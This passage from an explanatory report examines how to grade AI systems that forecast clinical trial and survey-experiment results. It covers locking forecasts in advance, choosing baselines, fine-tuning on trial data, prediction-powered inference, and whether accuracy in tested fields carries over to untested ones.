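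The trial had two main outcomes. *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* reports a hazard ratio of 0.75 for the narrower one, which combined three kinds of event, and 0.81 for the broader one, which combined four. The forecast of 0.78 falls between them and would look accurate against either. Yesil Science compares it with 0.75, but a grader would also want proof that Perlman and colleagues chose the narrower outcome in advance.

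Proof of when the model was locked matters even more. Yesil Science calls the model "locked" and says the simulation was finished before the results were public, but gives no date for the lock and no public record of it. The preprint appeared in late August 2026. Amgen, which makes evolocumab, had announced on October 2, 2025 that the trial had met its main goals, and planned to present the full results on November 8 (ConsultantLive, 2025). A forecast made between those dates couldn't have copied the hazard ratio, but its makers could have known that the trial had succeeded. With a standard error of 0.071, the ratio had to be below about 0.87 to show a significant benefit, so the announcement alone would have ruled out every forecast of a small effect. A dated fingerprint of the prediction from before October 2025 would show that it came before the announcement.

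Yesil Science also reports a backtest on 22 cardiovascular trials with 24 comparisons between arms. The model's predictions of success had a precision of 0.79 (the share of predicted successes that were real) and a sensitivity of 0.89 (the share of real successes it predicted). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.83. F1 doesn't count correctly predicted failures, so its meaning depends on how many of the comparisons were successes. If 17 of the 24 were, always predicting success would also give an F1 score of 0.83. The trials had finished before the researchers simulated them, so leakage is also possible.

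In the backtest, the model's ROC-AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have an event than to one who doesn't, was between 0.80 and 0.90. This shows that the model can predict who is likely to have a heart attack, but it doesn't show whether the model can predict how much a drug would lower that risk.

### BioinvestGPT's first six calls

In July 2026, BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up, gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent drug trials before the results were known. KSL reported that five of the first six forecasts were correct. The company says it uses DNA sequencing to simulate a human body that fits a trial's entry criteria, then tests a model of the drug on it.

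| Drug | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a type of muscular dystrophy | No significant benefit | Missed its goal |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Success |
| Wainua, for the heart | Weak benefit | Counted as correct |
| Ziltivekimab, for the heart | Failure | Failure |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Success |
| Pelacarsen, for the heart | Success | No reduction in major heart attacks or strokes |

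Giving the forecasts to a news agency was a reasonable way to lock them, because an independent party held dated copies. But outsiders can't check the exact wording, and the grade for Wainua depends on it. "Weak clinical benefit" could describe a trial that succeeded with a small effect or one that narrowly failed.

Six trials is also a small sample. Someone who flipped a coin for each trial would get at least five right about 11% of the time, and a forecaster with a long-run accuracy of 65% would do so about 32% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for BioinvestGPT's accuracy, based on five correct out of six, runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

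A coin flip is a weak baseline here. Four of the six drugs failed or showed only a weak benefit, so someone who predicted that result every time would have been right four times, one fewer than BioinvestGPT.

It is difficult to choose a better baseline from past success rates. The 12% approval rate covers the whole path from the first human trial to a regulator's decision, so it is too low for a single late-stage trial. A rate based on announcements is much too high. Lanier (2026), in *Phase III wins in May span gene therapy, gout, and pancreatic cancer*, counted 17 phase III trials with positive results in one month and only one that missed its main goal. If Wainua counts as a disappointment, a forecaster who gave each of the six drugs a 12% chance of success would have a Brier score of 0.27, and one who gave each a 94% chance, the share in Lanier's count, would score 0.59. Both are worse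 than the 0.25 from giving every drug a 50% chance. BioinvestGPT's verdicts, treated as certainties, score 0.17.

BioinvestGPT's correct prediction that the del-desiran trial would fail is probably the strongest evidence in its favor. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed, so investors had expected better. But one correct prediction against the consensus could be luck, and BioinvestGPT also made at least one wrong prediction.

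Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. BioinvestGPT predicted that the drug would succeed, but in September 2026 Novartis announced that a late-stage trial in people with a genetic risk factor had found no reduction in major heart attacks or strokes. Bragi Lovetrue, BioinvestGPT's co-founder, told Reuters that "we got the mechanism wrong" by ignoring inherited differences in the size of the particle. He may be right, but he found this explanation after seeing the result, when many explanations would fit. A fair test would add particle size to the model and record a forecast for another drug that lowers lipoprotein(a) before its trial results are known.

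Correct predictions call for the same caution, because a trial measures only a drug's average effect and can't confirm Lovetrue's claim that the simulations can pinpoint why a drug works or doesn't. The del-desiran forecast would have been graded correct whatever the model's reason for expecting the drug to fail.

More results are due before the end of 2026. BioinvestGPT predicts failure for two phase III trials of Biogen's litifilimab in lupus and for phase II studies of Takeda's zasocitinib in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Andy Plump, Takeda's research chief, told Reuters that he has "immense confidence" in how zasocitinib works and doubts that AI is close to making definitive predictions. Diana Gallagher of Biogen pointed out that only two biologic drugs have ever been approved for lupus, so an AI system that relies on past data may be prone to predict failure.

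To illustrate her objection, suppose there are four of these trials and all fail. BioinvestGPT would then have nine right out of ten. Coin flips would do that well only about 1% of the time, but always predicting failure would get eight right. To show that its simulations add something, the company needs to correctly predict more successes as well as failures, across many trials. If its true accuracy were 75% and a sensible baseline's were 65%, the gap would take about 75 trials to reach two standard errors.

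## Using the scores to train models and to judge unchecked answers

Trial results can be used to train AI models as well as to grade them, and researchers can use a small trial to correct a model's predictions. A user may also take a good score as a reason to trust the system on questions that no trial has tested. Relying on untested answers requires the most trust in the model, and correcting predictions requires the least, because the trial limits the harm from a bad prediction.

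### Fine-tuning on survey experiments

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models on SocSci210, a dataset they built from 210 survey experiments with 400,491 participants and 2.9 million answers. Each training example contains a participant's characteristics (such as age, race and income), the text the participant read, and a survey question. The model learns to give the answer the participant gave.

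The researchers then tested the models on experiments left out of training. For each arm and question, they measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the distribution of human answers. In the preprint, Kolluri and colleagues report that the better model's distributions were 26% closer to the human ones than before fine-tuning, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. In the conference version they give 36% and 15%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

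As with digital twins, matching people's answers more closely doesn't guarantee better predictions of treatment effects. Here is an invented experiment with two messages and a seven-point scale.

| | Average after message A | Average after message B | Effect of B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Model before fine-tuning | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Model after fine-tuning | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |

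The fine-tuned model's answers are much closer to people's answers in both arms, but its predicted effect is still wrong by 0.4 points. It is also less useful to a campaign, since it no longer shows that message B works better.

Training on part of an experiment helped much more with the rest of it. Kolluri and colleagues report gains of 71% for unseen arms and 49% for unseen questions. This is an easier task than predicting a new experiment, because the answers from one arm already show the model roughly where opinion stands.

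All 210 experiments came from one program funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Hullman and colleagues write that the 70 survey experiments used to test GPT-4 also came from an NSF initiative. The two sets may therefore overlap, so a grader should remove any shared experiments before testing a model trained on SocSci210 on those 70.

### Fine-tuning on drug trials

*DeepImagine* presents a method that predicts a trial's results by starting from a finished trial and changing one feature at a time. Suppose the goal is to predict how many patients will improve on 40 mg of a drug in a trial of 300 people over 65. The method might start from a trial in which 30% of 100 younger adults improved on 20 mg. A language model estimates how the 30% would change with 300 patients, then with the higher dose, then with the new trial's measure of improvement, and finally with older patients.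 The method repeats this from up to seven finished trials, averages the predictions for each arm, and predicts whether the arms will differ significantly.

The researchers trained four copies of Google's small Gemma model, one for each kind of change, on about 14,000 drug trials with at least 50 participants each. They tested the models on 701 questions from CT Open's Summer 2025 set. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" questions. Always answering "yes" would score about 39.

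| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, asked directly | 69.4 |
| GPT-5, shown similar trials | 72.4 |
| GPT-5, changing one feature at a time | 80.8 |
| Gemma, trained to predict results directly | 56.9 |
| Gemma, trained to get from a similar trial to the new one in one step | 63.2 |
| Gemma, trained to change one feature at a time | 81.2 |

Even after training on 127,000 results, the Gemma model that predicted results directly scored well below GPT-5, which had no extra training. The stepwise method raised GPT-5's score by 11 points without any training, so much of Gemma's gain probably comes from the method too. Fine-tuning still seems to let a small, cheap model match a much larger one, since the 0.4-point gap between them is far too small to show that either is better.

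Some of the training examples are better evidence about cause and effect than others. For changes of drug or dose, the researchers used 57,000 pairs of arms from the same trial, which are real comparisons and usually randomized. For changes of outcome, they used 82,000 pairs of results from the same arm. But no trial runs twice with different patients and everything else the same, so for changes in enrollment and eligibility they had GPT-5 invent results in between those of two real trials. They also added invented examples for changes of drug, dose and outcome, which brought the invented total to 180,000 of the 319,000 examples. A model trained on the invented examples learns GPT-5's predictions about older or sicker patients, which may be right but which no trial has checked.

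Enrolling more patients doesn't make a drug work better, so any steady shift the enrollment model learns must come from other differences between small and large trials, such as where researchers run them.

The Summer 2025 results were already public when the researchers did this work in 2026, so the 81.2 is a fair measure of forecasting only if none of the test trials were among the 14,000 training trials or the finished trials that the method started from.

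### What a model learns from trial results

Trials are scarce compared with the text that language models usually learn from. CT Open's training set, which Wang and colleagues released publicly, has 7,292 trials and 15,444 questions. Most of these trials started before 2020, unlike the test trials, so a model trained on them learns mostly about older drugs and standards of care. SocSci210 has 2.9 million answers, but they come from 1,194 experimental conditions. If one condition in each experiment is the control, that leaves fewer than 1,000 treatments. Extra respondents make the estimate of each effect more precise but don't give the model new effects to learn from.

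The results are also noisy. In the earlier example where half the drugs do nothing and the rest have trials with 80% power, significance testing gives the wrong verdict on 12.5% of the drugs. At that rate, about 910 of 7,292 trials would be mislabeled. This noise slows learning but doesn't bias it, for the same reason that sampling error doesn't change which system has the lower expected score. If true effects in a class of drugs have a standard deviation of 5 points and each trial has a standard error of 10, a model needs five times as many trials to learn the class's average effect as it would if the trials had no error.

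A more serious problem is that the model learns to predict what researchers report. In an earlier example, a drug's true effect was 4 points, but the trials that found a significant benefit reported 5.5 on average. A model trained only on those trials would learn to answer 5.5. If its developers then tested it on other trials with significant results, it would pass, because those trials overstate the effect too. A model trained on poorly blinded trials would likewise learn to count the effect of patients' expectations as part of the drug's effect.

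Training on significance labels also teaches the model to give larger trials higher probabilities. A drug that raises recovery from 40% to 45% in a trial with 2,000 patients per arm has about an 89% chance of a significant result, while one that raises it from 40% to 60% with 50 patients per arm has about a 53% chance. A well-trained model would correctly give the first trial the higher probability, so a company that chose drugs by those probabilities would pick the weaker one.

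Developers can fix most of these problems by training the model on the size of each effect and its standard error, and by including every registered trial that reported a result, significant or not. They can also score its forecasts after widening them for each trial's error, as a grader would. Trials that never reported a result would still be missing. Fine-tuning could also strengthen recall, because a model that had read a trial's result before fine-tuning can easily do well in training by remembering it. Recall doesn't help it predict the result of a trial that hasn't finished.

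### Correcting a prediction with a small trial

Researchers can use a model's predictions without trusting them if they also collect some human data. The approach, called prediction-powered inference, combines answers from n real people with the model's predictions for those same people and for N others from the same population. In the form that Hullman and colleagues describe, the estimate of an average is

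corrected average = Y − λ(F_n − F_N),

where Y is the average answer of the n people, F_n is the model's average prediction for them, and F_N is its average prediction for the N others. The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get.

Say 100 people read a message and rate a policy 58 out of 100 on average. The model predicts an average of 66 for these people and 64 for 10,000 others. It evidently overestimates support by about 8 points, but that error is in both predictions and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference suggests that the 100 people are 2 points more favorable than the population. Subtracting all 2 points from the human average (λ = 1) gives 56, and subtracting half of them (λ = 0.5) gives 57. Researchers choose λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions are worthless, λ will be close to zero and the estimate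 will be close to the human average. To get a treatment effect, researchers can estimate the average in each arm this way and take the difference.

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the model's predictions and individual people's answers. When N is very large, n people with the predictions give as much precision as n / (1 − ρ²) people without them.

| Correlation with individual answers | What 100 people are worth |
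|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 people |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

GPT-4's high correlation on survey experiments differs from this one because it compared average effects across treatments. A model can accurately predict that one message persuades more people than another and still be poor at predicting how any given reader will answer, since people with the same age, income and politics often disagree.

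The gains so far have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The predictions were worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions, a gain of about 13%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% on two large surveys. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the model's errors reliably would be just as happy with that data alone. Even a 13% gain may be worthwhile when each participant is expensive, as in a health trial.

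van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend the approach to randomized experiments in which researchers measure the outcome for only some participants and have predictions for all of them. They derive several estimators that stay unbiased for the average effect even in small samples, and provide software that helps researchers to divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

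### Using predictions inside an ordinary trial

In most trials, researchers know every participant's outcome under the treatment they received. They can still use predictions, because chance may have put more people who were likely to do better anyway in one arm. If a model predicted that the drug arm would do 3 points better than the placebo arm even without the drug, the researchers can subtract those 3 points from the measured difference.

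Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, propose a method of this kind called CALM. For each participant, a language model predicts the outcome under each treatment from her recorded characteristics and anything she wrote, such as her reasons for joining. CALM then does two things to each prediction:

1. It subtracts the average prediction for people with the same recorded characteristics. If the model is 5 points too optimistic about all of them, this removes the error.
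2. It multiplies what is left by a weight that depends on how closely the predictions track real outcomes among similar people. Where they don't track outcomes, the weight is near zero.

Ruan and colleagues prove that in large samples the estimate converges to the true effect even if the predictions are biased, and that it is at least as precise as a standard method that uses only the recorded characteristics.

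CALM was tested on data from BRIGHTEN, a set of smartphone trials of depression treatments that enrolled 2,193 Americans. In simulations based on these data, CALM's estimates varied less than the standard method's, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. The model's predictions helped even without the participants' written answers, so some of the gain came from its general knowledge.

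Models often predict better if the prompt includes a few participants and their actual outcomes as examples, but those outcomes then affect the predictions for everyone else in the trial. In the simulations, adding such predictions to the standard method as if they were ordinary characteristics biased the estimate, and the bias grew with the number of examples. On the real trial data, this approach produced a significantly negative effect, which the researchers attribute to the same bias. CALM avoids the problem by taking the examples from a separate part of the data and averaging over many random sets of them.

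CALM also found a significant effect among Hispanic women that the standard method missed. Since this is one subgroup among several, the effect needs confirmation in a new trial.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) tried a similar idea on three finished studies with GPT-4o-mini. When they asked the model directly whether each defendant in a criminal justice study would be arrested again, it answered no every time. So they showed it two defendants at a time, asked which was more likely to be arrested, and counted how often it picked each. They did the same with journal articles and students.

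| What chance decided | Outcome | Units | Gain, as extra sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a journal article was free to read | Citations after three years | 1,248 articles in five journals | Nearly 50% in *Science*, less in the other four |
| Which judge a defendant got | New arrest within four years | 1,003 defendants | None |
| Which algebra course a school used | Test score | 19,053 students | 3% |

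The model helped most with the articles, where it could read the abstracts, which a conventional statistical model can't easily use. In the algebra trial, the students' scores on an earlier test already predicted most of what the model could. With the defendants, GPT-4o-mini relied on past arrests, which usually predict new ones but didn't in this group.

The gain for journal articles comes with a risk, because the articles date from 2007 and the model may have learned which of them became famous. In a backtest, leakage only inflates the score, but here it could bias the estimated effect. If free access does increase citations and the model remembers every article's citation count, adjusting for the model's predictions would remove the whole effect, and free access would seem to do nothing.

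Lowe and colleagues looked for signs of leakage. Ratings of ten qualities, such as writing quality and the importance of the contribution, improved precision more than direct predictions of citations did. When they asked the model to suggest a journal for the articles from *Science*, it never named *Science* unprompted. Both results are reassuring, but neither rules out leakage. The model may rate a famous article as important because it is famous, and it could have learned that an article is highly cited without learning where it appeared. Using a model trained before the outcomes existed would settle the question.

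### Treating a track record as evidence

All these methods rely on human data for the question at hand. Someone with a very small trial could also treat the AI system's prediction as another source of evidence, weighted by its past accuracy. Suppose a system's predictions have typically missed the true effect by 4 points in earlier trials. It predicts that a new treatment will produce a gain of 15 points, while a small trial with a standard error of 10 finds a gain of 5. Weighting each by one over the square of its typical error gives the prediction 86% of the weight and a combined estimate of 13.6 points. But if the system's typical miss on this kind of treatment is really 12 points, the prediction should get only 41% of the weight, and the estimate falls to 9.1.

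The small trial is too imprecise to show which figure is right, so the answer depends on whether the old record applies to the new question, and would depend entirely on that if there were no trial.

### Why some questions never get a trial

Researchers run trials on only some of the questions people ask. Ethics committees won't let them assign people to smoke or go to prison. Some trials would cost too much or take decades. Doctors also shouldn't randomize patients unless there is genuine doubt about which treatment is better, so researchers don't run new trials to test whether antibiotics help with severe bacterial infections.

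The collections that graders use are even narrower. CT Open includes only drug trials with published results. The trials used to train the stepwise method had at least 50 participants, which leaves out many trials in rare diseases. The SocSci210 experiments mostly measure what people say in a survey, not what they do years later.

Because of this selection, a system's score could understate or overstate its accuracy on other questions. Graded questions are harder than average in one respect, because researchers don't run trials on questions whose answers everyone knows. But companies usually test a drug in large trials only after years of laboratory work and smaller studies, so a system has far more to read about it than about an obscure food supplement. Graded outcomes are also easier to measure than ungraded ones and usually arrive sooner.

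The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these matters more. Suppose people ask a system 1,000 causal questions, trials eventually test 100 of them, and the system is right on 75 of those. Its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere between 7.5% and 97.5%. A grader makes the same calculation for patients missing from a trial, but here 90% of the data are missing.

### From "validated here" to "valid there"

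Hullman and colleagues object to a common way of filling this gap, in which researchers show that a language model reproduces human results in some experiments, then use it to study situations for which they have no human data. Some make modest claims, for example that a model which plays an economic game realistically will still do so if the number of rounds changes. Others go much further, such as Binz and colleagues, who say that Centaur, a model they fine-tuned on psychology experiments, can predict behavior in any experiment that can be put into words.

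Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, argue that this step is safe only under two conditions. The first is no leakage, meaning that the model was not trained on the experiments used to test it or on others like them. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check this.

The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to what the researcher is studying. Suppose a model's predictions are 1 point too high for people who saw a message and 1 point too low for people who didn't. Its errors average zero, but its estimate of the message's effect is 2 points too high. Even a model with high accuracy can produce biased estimates. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis based on its labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals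 contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A researcher would need human data on a new question to verify this second condition for it, and anyone who had those data wouldn't need the simulation. Success on some questions can't guarantee that the errors will be harmless on others.

There is evidence that accuracy varies in this way. When Cui and colleagues had models repeat published experiments, the share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Hullman and colleagues add that people misjudge what a model's success implies. Someone who can define a metaphor can usually recognize one, but language models often pass one of these tests and fail the other. A good record on survey messages may therefore be weaker evidence that a model understands school policy, for example, than the same record would be for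 a human expert.

### The case for relying on a broad record

The best reply is that people often act without guarantees. Doctors prescribe drugs to pregnant women and to patients with several diseases, although trials often exclude both. Governments pass laws on the advice of economists whose earlier predictions nobody has scored. When researchers score human experts, the results can be poor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of laboratory skills, described above, forecasters expected AI to help substantially, and it didn't. An AI system that has predicted hundreds of trials well, across many fields that its developers left out of its training, has a better-documented record than most advisers.

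Such a record also lets graders estimate an upper limit on how often the system fails. Suppose it predicts well in all 20 fields they test. If those fields were a random sample of the fields people ask about, the graders could be 95% confident that the system fails in at most about 14% of the full set. With five successes out of five, the limit would be about 45%.

Hullman and colleagues accept a version of this reasoning. They describe work by Manning and Horton, who defined a large set of possible scenarios, tested a model on a random sample, and used the results to estimate its accuracy on the whole set. The estimate holds even if the model has memorized some of the scenarios, because those are as likely to be sampled as any others.

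Nobody can draw a random sample that includes questions no trial can answer, so the 14% applies only to fields that could have been picked for testing. The comparison with human experts has a similar weakness, because evidence that experts extrapolate badly doesn't show that AI systems extrapolate well.

Which side is right depends on what the answer is for. A researcher who wants to report a policy's measured effect needs human data, however well a model has predicted elsewhere. But a doctor whose patient needs treatment today has to choose even if no trial exists, so she should compare the AI system's record with that of whatever she would otherwise rely on. She should also allow a wider margin of error than the system's score implies. For example, if its predictions typically miss by 3 points within a familiar field, and its average error varies from field to field with a standard deviation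 of 4 points, its typical miss in a new field is √(9 + 16) = 5 points.

### Testing the step itself

Graders can test whether a record in some fields predicts performance in others:

1. Sort trials into fields, such as migraine drugs, vaccination reminders or job training, and set several fields aside.
2. Keep the set-aside trials out of everything that shapes the system, including fine-tuning, the examples in its prompts and the factor for shrinking its predictions.
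3. Use its scores in the other fields to forecast its score in each set-aside field, and publish the forecasts.
4. Lock its predictions for trials in those fields that haven't yet reported, and grade them when the results arrive.

The third step matters most because saying that accuracy carries over means predicting the score in the new field. If the system does worse than forecast, the shortfall shows how much wider the margins should be. The set-aside fields should include some with few earlier studies, since many of the questions that never get a trial have also been little studied. Graders could then see whether errors grow as the fields become less familiar. Kolluri and colleagues' results suggest that they might, since fine-tuning helped much less on new experiments than on new arms of familiar ones, even though the new experiments came from the same program.

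Random assignment outside a trial sometimes helps answer a question that no ethics committee would let researchers test. The defendants in Lowe and colleagues' second example come from a study of drug cases in the District of Columbia, where defendants were assigned to judges at random. Some judges gave longer sentences than others, so the original researchers could estimate how a longer sentence affects the chance of a new arrest. This assumes that a judge affects later arrests only through the sentence. Lotteries for oversubscribed schools or housing programs offer similar opportunities, and a system's locked predictions for them would be especially informative.

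A funder could also randomly sample the causal questions that people have asked an AI system and pay for trials to answer them. Suppose it draws 60 questions and runs trials for 50, because ethics or cost rules out the other 10. If the system is right on 35 of the 50, its accuracy on all 60 is between 58% and 75%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is far narrower than 7.5% to 97.5%, although 50 trials would be expensive.

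Random choice becomes more important as people start to use AI predictions to decide which trials to run. Hullman and colleagues discuss proposals to simulate many possible studies and carry out only the promising ones. Suppose a system recommends 30 of 100 ideas and 18 of them succeed in trials. Its success rate is 60%, but nobody learns how many of the 70 rejected ideas would have worked. If researchers also test 14 of the rejected ideas, chosen at random, and four succeed, then about 20 of the 70 would probably have worked, which is more than the 18 good ideas the system found.
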